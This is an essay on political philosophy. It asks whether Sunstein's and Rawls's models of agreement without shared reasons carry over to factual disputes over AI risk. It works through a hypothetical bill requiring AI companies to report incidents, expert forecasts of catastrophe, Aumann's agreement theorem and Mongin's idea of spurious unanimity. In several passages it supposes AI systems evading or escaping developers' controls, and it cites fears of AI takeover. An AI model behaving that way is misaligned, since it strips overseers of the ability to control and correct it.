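# Agreement on AI policy without shared reasons, when the disagreement is about facts

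## The two models of agreement and the factual dispute over AI risk

Two people can support the same law for reasons that have almost nothing in common. Suppose a bill would require companies that develop advanced AI to tell a regulator within fifteen days about any failure that injured someone or let a system get around the company's controls. Ruth supports the bill because she expects AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years, and she wants the government to see the warning signs. Tom thinks her forecast is fantasy. He supports the bill because he expects AI products to go wrong much as cars and medicines do, with some injuries and a lot of wasted money, and he thinks a regulator should keep count. Ruth and Tom care about the same things but disagree about what will happen.

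Political philosophy has a well-developed account of how people with conflicting views of religion, morality and justice can share laws and institutions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher John Rawls each proposed an answer. It is less clear whether their answers also fit Ruth and Tom, who disagree about facts. This matters because much of the public argument over AI is about forecasts.

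### Agreement on results and agreement on principles

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, described judges who sit in groups, have many cases and little time, and hold incompatible views about liberty and equality. If they had to settle those views first, they would never reach a verdict. Sunstein observed that they instead agree on who wins, and on a fairly narrow reason why, and leave the deeper questions alone. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. By his definition, a person who had completely theorized a subject would have a general theory and every step from it to the concrete conclusion, which hardly anyone has for anything.

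Such agreements come in three forms, depending on where the common ground lies:

- People may share an abstract principle and split over cases, as when everyone condemns murder but not everyone condemns abortion.
- They may share a mid-level principle while disagreeing both about the theory above it and the cases below it. A ban on racial discrimination can have support from people with no common theory of equality and no common view of affirmative action.
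- They may share a particular outcome, along with a low-level rule that accounts for it, and disagree about the theory.

Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particular outcomes, which is also the form that matters for Ruth and Tom. His central example of an outcome is a verdict, which is narrower than a statute. But he treated "high" and "low" as relative terms, like "big" and "old", and extended the idea to legal rules such as a speed limit. A reporting duty with a deadline and a list of reportable events is similar enough to a speed limit for the idea to apply. Ruth and Tom even share a low-level reason that holds on either forecast: a regulator can't respond to failures that nobody has told it about.

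Suppose the bill required companies to report "serious incidents" without defining the term. Ruth would take it to cover systems that evade human control, and Tom would take it to cover injured customers. They would have agreed on an abstraction and put off their dispute until someone had to apply it. Sunstein noticed that legislators often create agencies this way, settling on a word like "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving officials who had no part in the bargain to specify what it means. General support for "safe AI" is the same kind of agreement and commits people to very little.

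Sunstein meant his account mostly as a description of how law works, but he also defended the practice. He argued that it suits institutions with limited time and lets people show one another respect, since nobody has to attack a colleague's deepest commitments to decide a case about something else. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) wrote that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

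Legal Theory Lexicon's *Overlapping Consensus & Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (2004) starts from what Rawls called the problem of stability. A just society, as he conceived it, guarantees basic liberties, and free citizens will use those liberties to arrive at many different moral and religious doctrines. The problem is to explain why they would all keep supporting the principles that protect the liberties. Rawls answered that each citizen could find grounds for those principles within their own doctrine. A Catholic might reach them through natural law and a secular humanist by some other route. An overlapping consensus exists when citizens endorse the same political conception of justice, each from their own moral or religious starting point.

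Sunstein contrasted the two ideas in a footnote to his lectures. He was looking for agreement on particulars among people who disagree about general principles. He read Rawls as more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions and put that agreement to political use. Sunstein accepted that both happen, and he later softened the contrast. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) counted agreements on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech as incompletely theorized too. He held that these agreements make it possible to write constitutions, while agreements on particular practices make it possible to live under them.

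Sunstein's model better fits the scale of a fifteen-day reporting duty. Rawls was concerned with constitutional essentials, which are much more fundamental than a disclosure rule for one industry. The structure of his model might still carry over, with each side wholeheartedly supporting the same thing for its own reasons. In both models, though, the underlying disagreements are chiefly about what is good and what is right.

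### How facts and values enter a policy view

A factual disagreement is about what is true or will happen, including how likely an event is and when it will come. A moral disagreement is about what is good or right, or which trade-offs are worth making. Most views on policy depend on both facts and values, and a small calculation shows how the two combine.

Someone who judges the bill by its expected costs and benefits will support it if

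p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of the risk that the duty removes, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the cost of the duty. Let the duty cost $500 million over its lifetime (all the figures here are invented). Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the loss at $10 trillion, and she thinks reporting would remove 1% of the risk. Her expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. Tom gives catastrophe no weight. He is sure that AI products will do $20 billion of ordinary damage, and he thinks reporting would prevent 5% of it, which makes $1 billion. Both sums exceed the cost, so both people support the bill.

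Ruth breaks even on the duty when she puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%. If she came to think the chance was 0.1%, her benefit would fall to $100 million, and she would have no reason left to pay for the duty unless she adopted Tom's reason.

A change in values can also reverse the result, even if the probability stays at 0.1%. A third person might count the loss of all the generations who would never be born, and so put L at $100 trillion. The benefit is then $1 billion, and the bill passes the test again. This person and the less worried Ruth make the same forecast but reach opposite conclusions. Values can affect the cost side too. Someone who thinks it wrong for the state to compel disclosure may not accept that C is a sum of money.

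The term r, which is easy to overlook, is factual. Two people could agree entirely about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether a report to a regulator makes anyone safer. Nobody can tell from a vote for the bill which of the four terms produced it.

### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have strong records at predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75%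 chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, is at the other end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues announced that they all now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will more likely than not arrive during 2027. Even the most bullish of them had previously given it only even odds of arriving before 2029. They were reacting to an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the work.

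It is tempting to subtract 2027 from 2050 and call the result the size of the disagreement. That would be a mistake, because the two groups are dating different events:

- Lifland and colleagues mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss every human one than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. This could happen inside a single firm, out of public view.
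- The panel's AGI has to be on commercial sale. It has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It can cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. And most of the panel has to agree that it exists.

The forecasts also have different conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August the AI Futures Project had already decided to forecast progress at the fastest technically feasible pace, without allowing for government intervention. The panel's date of 2050 is not conditional on the absence of a slowdown, but it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel also answered about six months before METR published its estimate. Someone could therefore consistently expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody intervenes,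 expect governments to intervene, and give a much later date for AGI.

Still, differences of definition probably don't account for most of the gap. AI that could replace the world's best researchers would be unlikely to need two more decades to learn accountancy. People also disagree about the near-term milestone. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the method behind the short forecasts. He argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply, and that the difference is growing. Outsiders have trouble judging who is right because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most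 important evidence behind METR's estimate.

Forecasts of catastrophe vary even more. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The middle column below, for which the experts did not have to assume either scenario, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

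| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

As the right-hand column shows, an expert can accept everything Ruth believes about the speed of AI and still put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 1%. Ruth and Tom therefore have two factual disputes, one about when very capable AI will arrive and another about how dangerous it will be, and settling the first would not settle the second. The choice of period can also matter a lot. In the middle column, the median expert's estimate is below Ruth's invented break-even point of 0.5% for 2030 and above it for 2050.

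Some prominent people give far higher estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts its panel's estimates with that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who it says puts the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones reports that his view is an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

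Tom can find support in the same survey. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the general public 35%. The panel most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. It would be worse than the everyday harms Tom has in mind, but much closer to them than to what Ruth has in mind. The median expert thinks it is about thirty times as likely by 2050 as the catastrophe in the table.

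IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. Comparing this with the panel's 0.3% by 2030 exaggerates the disagreement between experts, because the two studies define "catastrophe" differently. The MIT researchers counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $110 billion would be a catastrophe in their study but only a "major harm event" in the panel's.

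Medians also don't show how unsure each forecaster is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own answers. So, unlike Ruth and Tom, many real supporters of a reporting law give some weight to both stories, and their support may not depend on either one alone.

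Suppose, though, that the bill passes with the votes of people like Ruth and Tom. At most one of them is right about the catastrophe. Sunstein and Rawls defended agreement among people with different values. Does their case also justify agreement among people with different forecasts? And will the agreement last, given that events over the next few years could undermine Ruth's reason for it, or Tom's?

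## Whether the two models already cover disputes about facts

Both models deal mainly with conflicts of value, but they also involve facts. If they covered factual disagreement from the start, the case for shared laws may already apply to Ruth and Tom.

### Factual reasons in the original accounts

Sunstein's first examples of people who support the same result for different reasons include the protection of endangered species. Some people support it because they believe we have obligations to species, or to nature itself. Others think that species keep ecosystems stable, or that an obscure plant may contain a medicine. The obligations are moral reasons, but the claims about ecosystems and medicines are largely factual, and biologists could in principle show that they are false.

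He also discussed *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision in which the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion. The decision still stood when he gave his lectures, and he described the different reasons judges might have for not overruling it. Some would want to respect precedent, and others would appeal to women's equality or to privacy. Still others would think that bans fail at their own purpose because they rarely protect fetuses in practice. These judges could agree with opponents of abortion about the value of a fetus, and would have a reason to change sides if someone showed that bans did protect fetuses.

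The most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges. Sunstein relied on an account by Stephen Breyer, who had served on the commission. Some people urged the seven commissioners to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the commissioners disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to the amount of crime prevented. The commission gave up on both approaches and used the average of past sentences as its main guide, which got around both the moral disagreement and the missing evidence.

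So people can bring factual reasons to an incompletely theorized agreement. But Ruth and Tom's case is harder than these examples. Someone who protects a forest for its medicines can accept that it also keeps the ecosystem stable. The sentencing commissioners were all missing the same knowledge and weren't relying on opposite predictions. Ruth can accept Tom's reason for the reporting bill, since she also expects AI products to go wrong in ordinary ways, but Tom thinks her reason is false.

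In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) came closer to their situation with the "burdens of judgment", the causes of disagreement among people who reason competently and in good faith. These include conflicting and complex evidence that is hard to assess, and the way a person's whole experience of life shapes how they weigh evidence. He noted that the burdens affect beliefs about what is true as well as decisions about what to do. Forecasts of AI catastrophe fit this description well because the evidence is indirect, companies keep some of it secret, and the systems that matter most don't exist yet.

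However, calling a disagreement reasonable doesn't resolve it. Rawls distinguished conflicts between religious and philosophical doctrines, conflicts between groups with different interests (classes, sexes, ethnic groups), and conflicts that come from the burdens of judgment. He thought that citizens with irreconcilable doctrines could still share political reasons, and that just institutions could make conflicts of interest much less severe. But he wrote that conflicts from the burdens of judgment always exist and limit how much agreement is possible. He would probably have regarded Ruth and Tom as reasonable people, but he didn't offer overlapping consensus as a way to bridge a difference like theirs.

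### An extension to AI policy

In 2021 the AI governance researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's model to their field. They worried about a split between people who study present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people who study what much more capable systems might do. They argued that the two groups could promote the same policies without settling their differences. In their view, incompletely theorized agreements suit "pervasive scientific uncertainty" as well as deep ethical questions, especially when nobody knows where to get the information that would settle the matter.

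Their candidates for agreement included norms for publishing research that others might misuse, rules for military AI and measures against AI-enabled disinformation. They also suggested limits on opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. Someone worried about the present might want these limits because companies profit from surveillance, while someone worried about the distant future might want them for fear that one party or generation will use AI to lock in its values permanently.

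Stix and Maas supported the idea with three historical cases. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of nanotechnology. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975, by contrast, agreed on common standards for work with recombinant DNA. A community of technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them.

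These cases are decent evidence that experts have more influence when they act together, but weaker evidence that they don't need shared reasons. The opponents of missile defence shared an unusually well-developed theory of nuclear deterrence, and they spread it among policymakers.

Stix and Maas set two conditions for using the method. First, the disagreement must look intractable for now, either because nothing is likely to settle it soon or because people lack the time to work through it. Second, the parties must share a practical problem that needs urgent attention.

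The AI dispute is only partly intractable. Whether a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 should be clear by 2028, at least to the AI companies. It is much harder to find out how dangerous such a system would be. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and none happens. This outcome was 99% likely on the lower forecast and 90% likely on the higher, so it favours the lower by a factor of only 1.1.

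Some of the difficulty is also avoidable. Anthropic chose to redact the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, and a law could require companies to show such evidence to a regulator. Even the fifteen-day reporting duty would make the dispute slightly less intractable, because it would give officials a record of how often AI systems get around their controls. Legislators still easily meet the other form of the condition, since few of them have time to master the evidence before they vote.

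The urgency condition causes more trouble, because how urgent the problem is depends on the forecasts in dispute. Ruth wants the bill passed this year because she expects a catastrophe soon, while Tom could wait. Judges don't have this difficulty, because they have to decide a case on the docket however important they think it is. Stix and Maas admitted that they were assuming AI issues are urgent and the underlying debates are intractable, and that others might contest either assumption. They expected most scholars of AI policy to share their sense of urgency, and they may well be right, but Tom is not one of those scholars.

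Perhaps people can also agree on urgency for different reasons. Tom might want the bill now because AI products are already injuring people. But under the invented figures from earlier, his urgency would be much weaker than Ruth's. If Ruth's expected benefit of $10 billion is spread over five years, and the $500 million cost over ten, then by her estimate a year's delay would lose $2 billion in benefits and save $50 million in costs, a net loss of $1.95 billion. If Tom's expected benefit of $1 billion is also spread over ten years, then by his estimate the same delay would lose $100 million and save $50 million, a net loss of $50 million.

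Suppose that another year of debate would produce a version of the bill that costs an eighth less. This would save about $56 million of the remaining $450 million, so Tom should prefer to wait. Ruth should not, even if the debate would reduce the cost of the duty to zero. They agree that the bill is worth passing but disagree about whether to pass it now, because they still disagree about the forecast they had agreed to set aside.

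### Seven arguments for leaving deep questions open

Sunstein gave seven arguments for incompletely theorized agreements. Some would apply to almost any disagreement, while others depend on the disagreement being about values.

His argument from limited time and capacity applies most easily to disputes about facts. A legislator who had to settle the date of AGI before voting would have to weigh METR's measurements against Naam's criticism of the trend lines, and even professional AI forecasters haven't been able to settle that date.

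Sunstein also pointed out that these agreements let a divided society reach decisions, and that society would be unstable if every small dispute reopened the fundamental ones. This holds whether the fundamental dispute is over abortion or the speed of AI progress.

Sunstein's argument that incomplete agreements leave room for "new facts and perspectives" may work better for forecasts than for values. He thought that a legal system with a finished theory of equality would become rigid, and he was mostly thinking of moral change, such as the growing acceptance of homosexual relationships. Opinions about AI can change much faster. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts forward by at least a year largely because of one estimate. Suppose the reporting bill began by declaring that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2030. If none came, legislators would have to amend the law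 in 2031 or leave a false statement in it. A duty to report certain failures within fifteen days contains no forecast that could turn out false.

Sunstein's argument about the losing side applies only partly to disputes about facts. When judges avoid grand theories, he wrote, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because their theory survives and may win another case. Similarly, if a law includes no forecast, Tom can vote for its reporting duty and still oppose a licensing scheme next year without anyone saying he has already endorsed a prediction of doom. But part of the reason for protecting losing moral theories is that many of them have something to offer. When two forecasts contradict each other, a society has an interest in finding out which was worse and giving less weight to the person who made it, so an arrangement that spares every forecast has the drawback of protecting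 bad forecasters.

The argument from mutual respect depends heavily on the kind of belief involved. Sunstein was thinking of defining commitments, such as the belief that a fetus is a human being, which he thought judges should try not to challenge even when they reaffirmed *Roe*. For most people, a view about when AGI will arrive is not that kind of commitment. Ruth doesn't insult Tom by telling him about a mistake in his reasoning, and keeping quiet might be more condescending.

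Sunstein made exceptions that point the same way. He accepted that disagreeing with someone can be a mark of respect, and he allowed people to contest commitments that rest on "demonstrable errors of fact or logic". The exception for demonstrable errors covers fewer forecasts than it seems to, because nobody can show that a 10% forecast was wrong merely because the event didn't happen. But it does cover errors in the reasoning behind a forecast, such as treating the MIT study's "catastrophe" and the Forecasting Research Institute's as the same event. Sunstein also allowed people to contest commitments when they need to do so to solve a genuine problem. A government deciding whether to halt the training of new AI systems could hardly avoid asking how likely a catastrophe is.

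The argument from plural values doesn't apply to factual disputes. Sunstein believed that human goods are too diverse to rank on one scale, so any single theory of free speech or property will distort some of them. Such pluralism is a reason not to expect a single answer to questions about values, but whether AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 does have a single answer. Forecasters do well to consult several models of AI progress because any one is likely to contain errors, but they combine the models to estimate that answer more accurately.

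Finally, incomplete agreements suit a legal system that takes its precedents as fixed. The Sentencing Commission could use a long record of past sentences, but there is no record of how societies have handled machines that can replace their own designers. Tom tries to supply one by comparing AI with cars and medicines. Sunstein warned that an analogy works only if two things are alike in the relevant respects, and that an analogy about facts gives at most a judgment of probability. Ruth and Tom disagree about whether AI is like a medicine in the relevant respects.

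The arguments that hold for forecasts are mostly practical. They give Ruth and Tom a reason to vote before settling the forecast, but no reason to stop arguing about it. Sunstein saw no taboo on bringing large theories of the good or the right into democratic politics, so it would be odd to bar legislators from arguing about probabilities.

### Public reason and disputed science

Public reason requires people to argue about basic political questions in terms that others can reasonably accept. Rawls allowed such arguments to use scientific methods and conclusions only when these are not controversial, a rule that *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* calls the "Scientific Standard Stricture". The paper explains that the rule is supposed to keep public reason determinate and public, but objects that Rawls didn't explain when science counts as non-controversial, or justify the restriction.

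If applied to the reporting bill, Rawls's rule would exclude both forecasts. Ruth's 10% is controversial, and so is Tom's complete dismissal of the risk, since the median expert gives a catastrophe a 5% chance by 2100. That leaves the modest reason they share, that the regulator needs to hear about failures. Sunstein's advice leads to the same result. Strictly, Rawls's rule doesn't govern anything as minor as a reporting duty. It would matter more for an AI law that restricted a basic liberty.

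Many philosophers have thought that public reason needn't cover factual disputes. Bellolio (2025), in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification*, identifies two reasons they give. One is that such disputes aren't important enough. Harry Brighouse argued that revising your moral beliefs, unlike revising your empirical ones, may make you a different person. Andrew Lister thought that a quarrel about supply and demand doesn't raise the kind of problem public reason is meant to solve. If they are right, Ruth can rely on her forecast in public even if nobody else accepts it. Bellolio replies that any politician could then justify a policy with any factual claim, however absurd, and cites presidents who have called climate change a hoax.

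The other reason is that experts can easily settle factual disputes. Catriona McKinnon held that denying man-made global warming is outside the limits of reasonable disagreement. Lawrence Torcello went further and held that it is never reasonable to disregard expert opinion in favour of non-expert opinion.

Many citizens do reject parts of mainstream science, though, and philosophers can't easily dismiss all of them as irrational. *Should Liberal Communities Respect Bad Believers* (2024) argues that this creates a dilemma, because public reason is supposed to avoid controversial premises, but a sensible climate policy has to rest on climate science, which is controversial among the public. *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021) finds the same difficulty with evolution, vaccines and genetically modified organisms. According to *Public Deliberation, Public Reason,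 and Concern for Truth*, some critics claim that Rawls's view ruled out an appeal to the shared standards of evidence that people needed during the COVID pandemic. That claim is hard to reconcile with his later restatement of his theory, in which the parties who choose principles of justice must also agree on guidelines for public inquiry and on what knowledge is relevant.

Bellolio concludes that the state owes citizens a justification for the factual premises of coercive laws as well as for the moral ones. He gives three arguments:

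- Factual and moral beliefs are often inseparable. Christianity depends on a historical claim about the resurrection, and for many Americans a view about climate change has become a badge of political loyalty.
- Facts and values do equivalent work in a policy. During the pandemic, governments needed claims about how the virus spread and also a judgment about how to weigh the lives of the old against the schooling of the young. If the moral half of the argument needs a public justification, so does the factual half.
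- People differ in what they regard as reliable knowledge. Some who reject the scientific consensus are sincere, and may reason as well as those who accept it, but they have put their trust in the wrong authorities.

The duty is limited. A government would owe creationists a justification for teaching evolution, but wouldn't have to put creationism in the textbooks.

Most of this literature concerns laypeople who reject an expert consensus. In the AI dispute, the experts themselves disagree widely, so Tom can't use Torcello's rule to decide whether to follow the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel or Dario Amodei. Disagreement about AI risk is therefore more plausibly reasonable, in Rawls's sense, than climate denial, and there is a stronger case for owing each side a justification.

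Bellolio's argument about identity also complicates the earlier point about respect. Someone who gave up a career to work on preventing an AI takeover has built part of their life around a forecast, and someone who founded an AI company believing such fears are foolish may have done the same. Brighouse's claim that changing an empirical belief leaves a person's identity intact would sound strange to both of them. Their personal stake in these forecasts gives other people some reason to be tactful about them, but no reason to think them more accurate.

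Philosophers have looked for ways to allow appeals to disputed science without simply picking a side. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason Liberalism and the Certification of Scientific Claims*, takes up Andrew Reid's question of when a scientific claim should count as "fixed", or beyond reasonable disagreement. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* builds on Gregor Betz's suggestion that democratic principles favour hedged scientific claims, and uses theories of public justification to explain why hedging is valuable. A hedged claim about AI might be that experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe and that many of them don't consider it negligible. Tom could accept this as an accurate report of expert opinion and still think the experts are wrong. The hedged claim might be enough to justify a cheap reporting duty, but it would be weak support for the expensive or coercive measures that the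 people most worried about AI often want.

Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, is more pessimistic. He imagines a population divided into Affirmers, who firmly believe some factual claim, and Deniers, who firmly reject it. Their values don't differ in any way that affects policy, so they would agree about what to do if they agreed about the fact. They have shared their evidence and debated for a long time, but neither side has changed its mind. Each side also has a theory of why apparently rational people on the other side are so badly mistaken.

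Kappel asks what the state may legitimately do. He calls a policy legitimate if people have some reason to respect it even when they think it is the wrong policy. Legitimacy is useful only if people can recognise it while still disagreeing about what is right. Kappel considers the familiar accounts of what could make a policy legitimate in such a case and finds that none clearly works.

Unlike the Affirmers and Deniers, Ruth and Tom want the same law, so the state can pass the reporting bill without choosing between their forecasts. If Kappel is right that there may be no legitimate way to choose, policies that both sides already support become more valuable. Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich reach a similar position from within public reason. Bellolio reports their argument that people who reasonably disagree about science should return to shared ground, just as they should when they reasonably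 disagree about values. But the shared ground may not be large enough. Ruth may also want a halt to the training of the most advanced systems, and on that question she and Tom would be an Affirmer and a Denier.

### Lasting disagreement as a sign of error

One objection to setting factual disagreements aside has nothing to do with legitimacy. If two people know each other's opinions and still disagree about a fact, at least one of them may be reasoning badly.

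In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a theorem about when people can agree to disagree. He assumed that two people start from the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either has seen any evidence, and that both update those probabilities correctly. He also assumed that their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both people know both estimates, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Under these assumptions, the two estimates must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

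The proof is short. Let A be the event in question, and let M be the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the two people, in the sense that both know the truth lies in M, both know that the other knows it, and so on. The different bodies of evidence that the first person might have divide M into separate pieces. If it is common knowledge that her estimate is q₁, then her estimate must be q₁ on every piece. The probability of A across the whole of M is a weighted average of the probabilities on the pieces, so

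P(A | M) = q₁

The same reasoning applied to the second person gives P(A | M) = q₂. Both people started with the same P, so q₁ = q₂.

Suppose that two forecasters both start by giving an AI disaster a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. One of them sees evidence that is nine times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Her odds rise to 9 to 9, which is 50%. The other sees independent evidence that is nine times as likely if the disaster isn't coming. His odds fall to 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. When they tell each other their estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence must have been and take it into account. The odds become 9 to 81, and both return to 10%. Exchanging estimates has let them pool their evidence, whereas averaging the estimates would have given about 26%.

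The economist Robin Hanson, partly in work with Tyler Cowen, applied results like Aumann's to real people, who hear each other's opinions all the time and go on disagreeing. Hanson and Cowen argued that most of them aren't seeking the truth as honestly as they suppose, because they trust their own judgment more than they have grounds to. On this view, a persistent gap between Ruth's forecast and Tom's is a sign of a mistake. If they leave the gap unresolved, as Sunstein's judges can with a conflict of values, they also leave the mistake uncorrected.

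One reply is that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply because people have different priors. Ruth might start from the thought that more intelligent beings tend to displace less intelligent ones, and Tom from the long history of failed predictions of doom. If Tom gives catastrophe a probability of exactly zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Kappel makes a similar point when he considers the objection that Affirmers and Deniers should lose confidence when they discover they can't agree. He assumes that people with different background beliefs can rationally trust different authorities and interpret the same evidence differently.

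Hanson answered by asking where the priors came from. If Ruth would have had Tom's priors had she grown up in his family, she needs a reason to think her upbringing was a better guide to the truth about AI, and most people can't give one. This should make Ruth and Tom less comfortable with answering "we just start from different places", though it doesn't prove that their priors should be the same, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires that.

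Another reply is that people have private evidence. Employees of AI companies see systems and test results that nobody else can see, so they may have good grounds for forecasts that look strange to outsiders. In Aumann's theorem, though, private evidence doesn't justify disagreement. The two forecasters in the example had private evidence and still came to agree, because each trusted the other to interpret it correctly and report an honest estimate. Tom can't trust an AI executive in this way, because he can't tell whether the executive is alarmed by what the company has seen or wants investors to believe that its products are extraordinarily powerful. Private evidence can therefore keep the dispute going even if nobody has made an error. People could still try to resolve it by getting the evidence released or having someone trusted by both sides inspect it.

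A third reply is that moral questions may have right answers too. If so, lasting moral disagreement might also be a sign of error, and factual disagreement would have no special defect. Rawls could accept that moral questions have right answers. He wrote that people affirm many reasonable doctrines, not all of which can be true, at least as judged from within any one of them. We can welcome the agreement of a Catholic and an atheist on freedom of worship without thinking that both are right about God. So Ruth and Tom's agreement can't be disqualified just because at most one of them is right about the catastrophe.

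I think this last reply succeeds against the claim that factual disagreement makes a shared policy illegitimate, but a practical difference remains.

Evidence about AI will keep emerging, and some of it will bear directly on what Ruth and Tom believe, whereas Catholics and atheists can't expect comparable evidence about their own beliefs.

The details of the bill also depend on who is right. If Tom is right, a quarterly report would probably serve the regulator just as well and cost companies less. If Ruth is right, fifteen days may be far too long to wait for news that a system has escaped its controls. Stix and Maas warned of this kind of problem when they wrote that an early agreement on one policy could cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. They also thought such agreements could prove brittle and were better as a stopgap than as a permanent solution.

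Ruth and Tom can vote for the bill together and keep arguing about the forecast. If they stop arguing, legislators may take their two votes as a sign that the bill is well designed. But the votes might be only what the philosopher Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity, a shared preference without shared reasons.

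## Whether agreement from opposite forecasts counts for anything

Economists usually assume that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, the society should prefer it too. They call this the Pareto principle. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that the principle is too broad because it treats agreement for different reasons the same as agreement for shared reasons. In his view, unanimity has no normative force when people's reasons differ. If he is right, the fact that Ruth and Tom both want the reporting bill gives a legislator no reason to vote for it.

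### The bridge and the duel

Mongin imagined a poor country with old traditions and a fast-growing neighbour across the river. An international organisation will pay for a bridge if the people of the poor country agree, and they all do. The modernisers among them want the old way of life to disappear, and they expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and techniques to make that happen. The traditionalists think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so they expect the bridge to make life slightly more convenient without affecting the traditions they love.

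If the modernisers have made the better forecast, the traditionalists will hate the result. Mongin concluded that the organisation shouldn't treat the country's unanimous preference as a reason to build the bridge.

Mongin reasoned that anyone who decides for a society needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. Someone's preference for reading over exercise, for example, doesn't show that libraries deserve more public money. The Pareto principle also doesn't let the decision-maker use outside considerations, so only the people's own reasons are left. When those reasons conflict, the decision-maker has no way to choose between them. Mongin therefore thought the unanimous preference left open whether the bridge was a good idea.

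Mongin also described a version with no factual dispute. Everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want the traditions to go but would rather not help the poor, who might then demand more political power. The "sentimentalists" want to help the poor but are sorry to lose the traditions. Each group thinks the good outweighs the bad, so both want the bridge. Mongin gave this agreement no more weight than the agreement in the version with a factual dispute.

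This second version makes it hard to use Mongin's argument against Ruth and Tom in particular. If people must have the same reasons before their agreement counts, the agreements that Sunstein and Rawls defended don't count either. A critic needs a narrower objection to show that factual disagreement is worse than moral disagreement.

One candidate comes from a story about two gentlemen who agree to fight to the death at dawn. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, supposed that each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, the duel is worth

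0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10

to each of them, which is better than nothing, so both prefer to fight. But their chances of winning can't add up to 170%. A man with these values should fight only if his chance of winning is above five in six, and if one man's chance is that high, the other's is below one in six. No single forecast could make the duel a good idea for both.

Gilboa and colleagues claimed only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it. They didn't conclude that it should not take place. They found unanimity more convincing when people have the same beliefs or the same tastes, where tastes are views of how good each outcome would be. The duellists share neither, but Ruth and Tom have the same tastes.

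### The no-betting test

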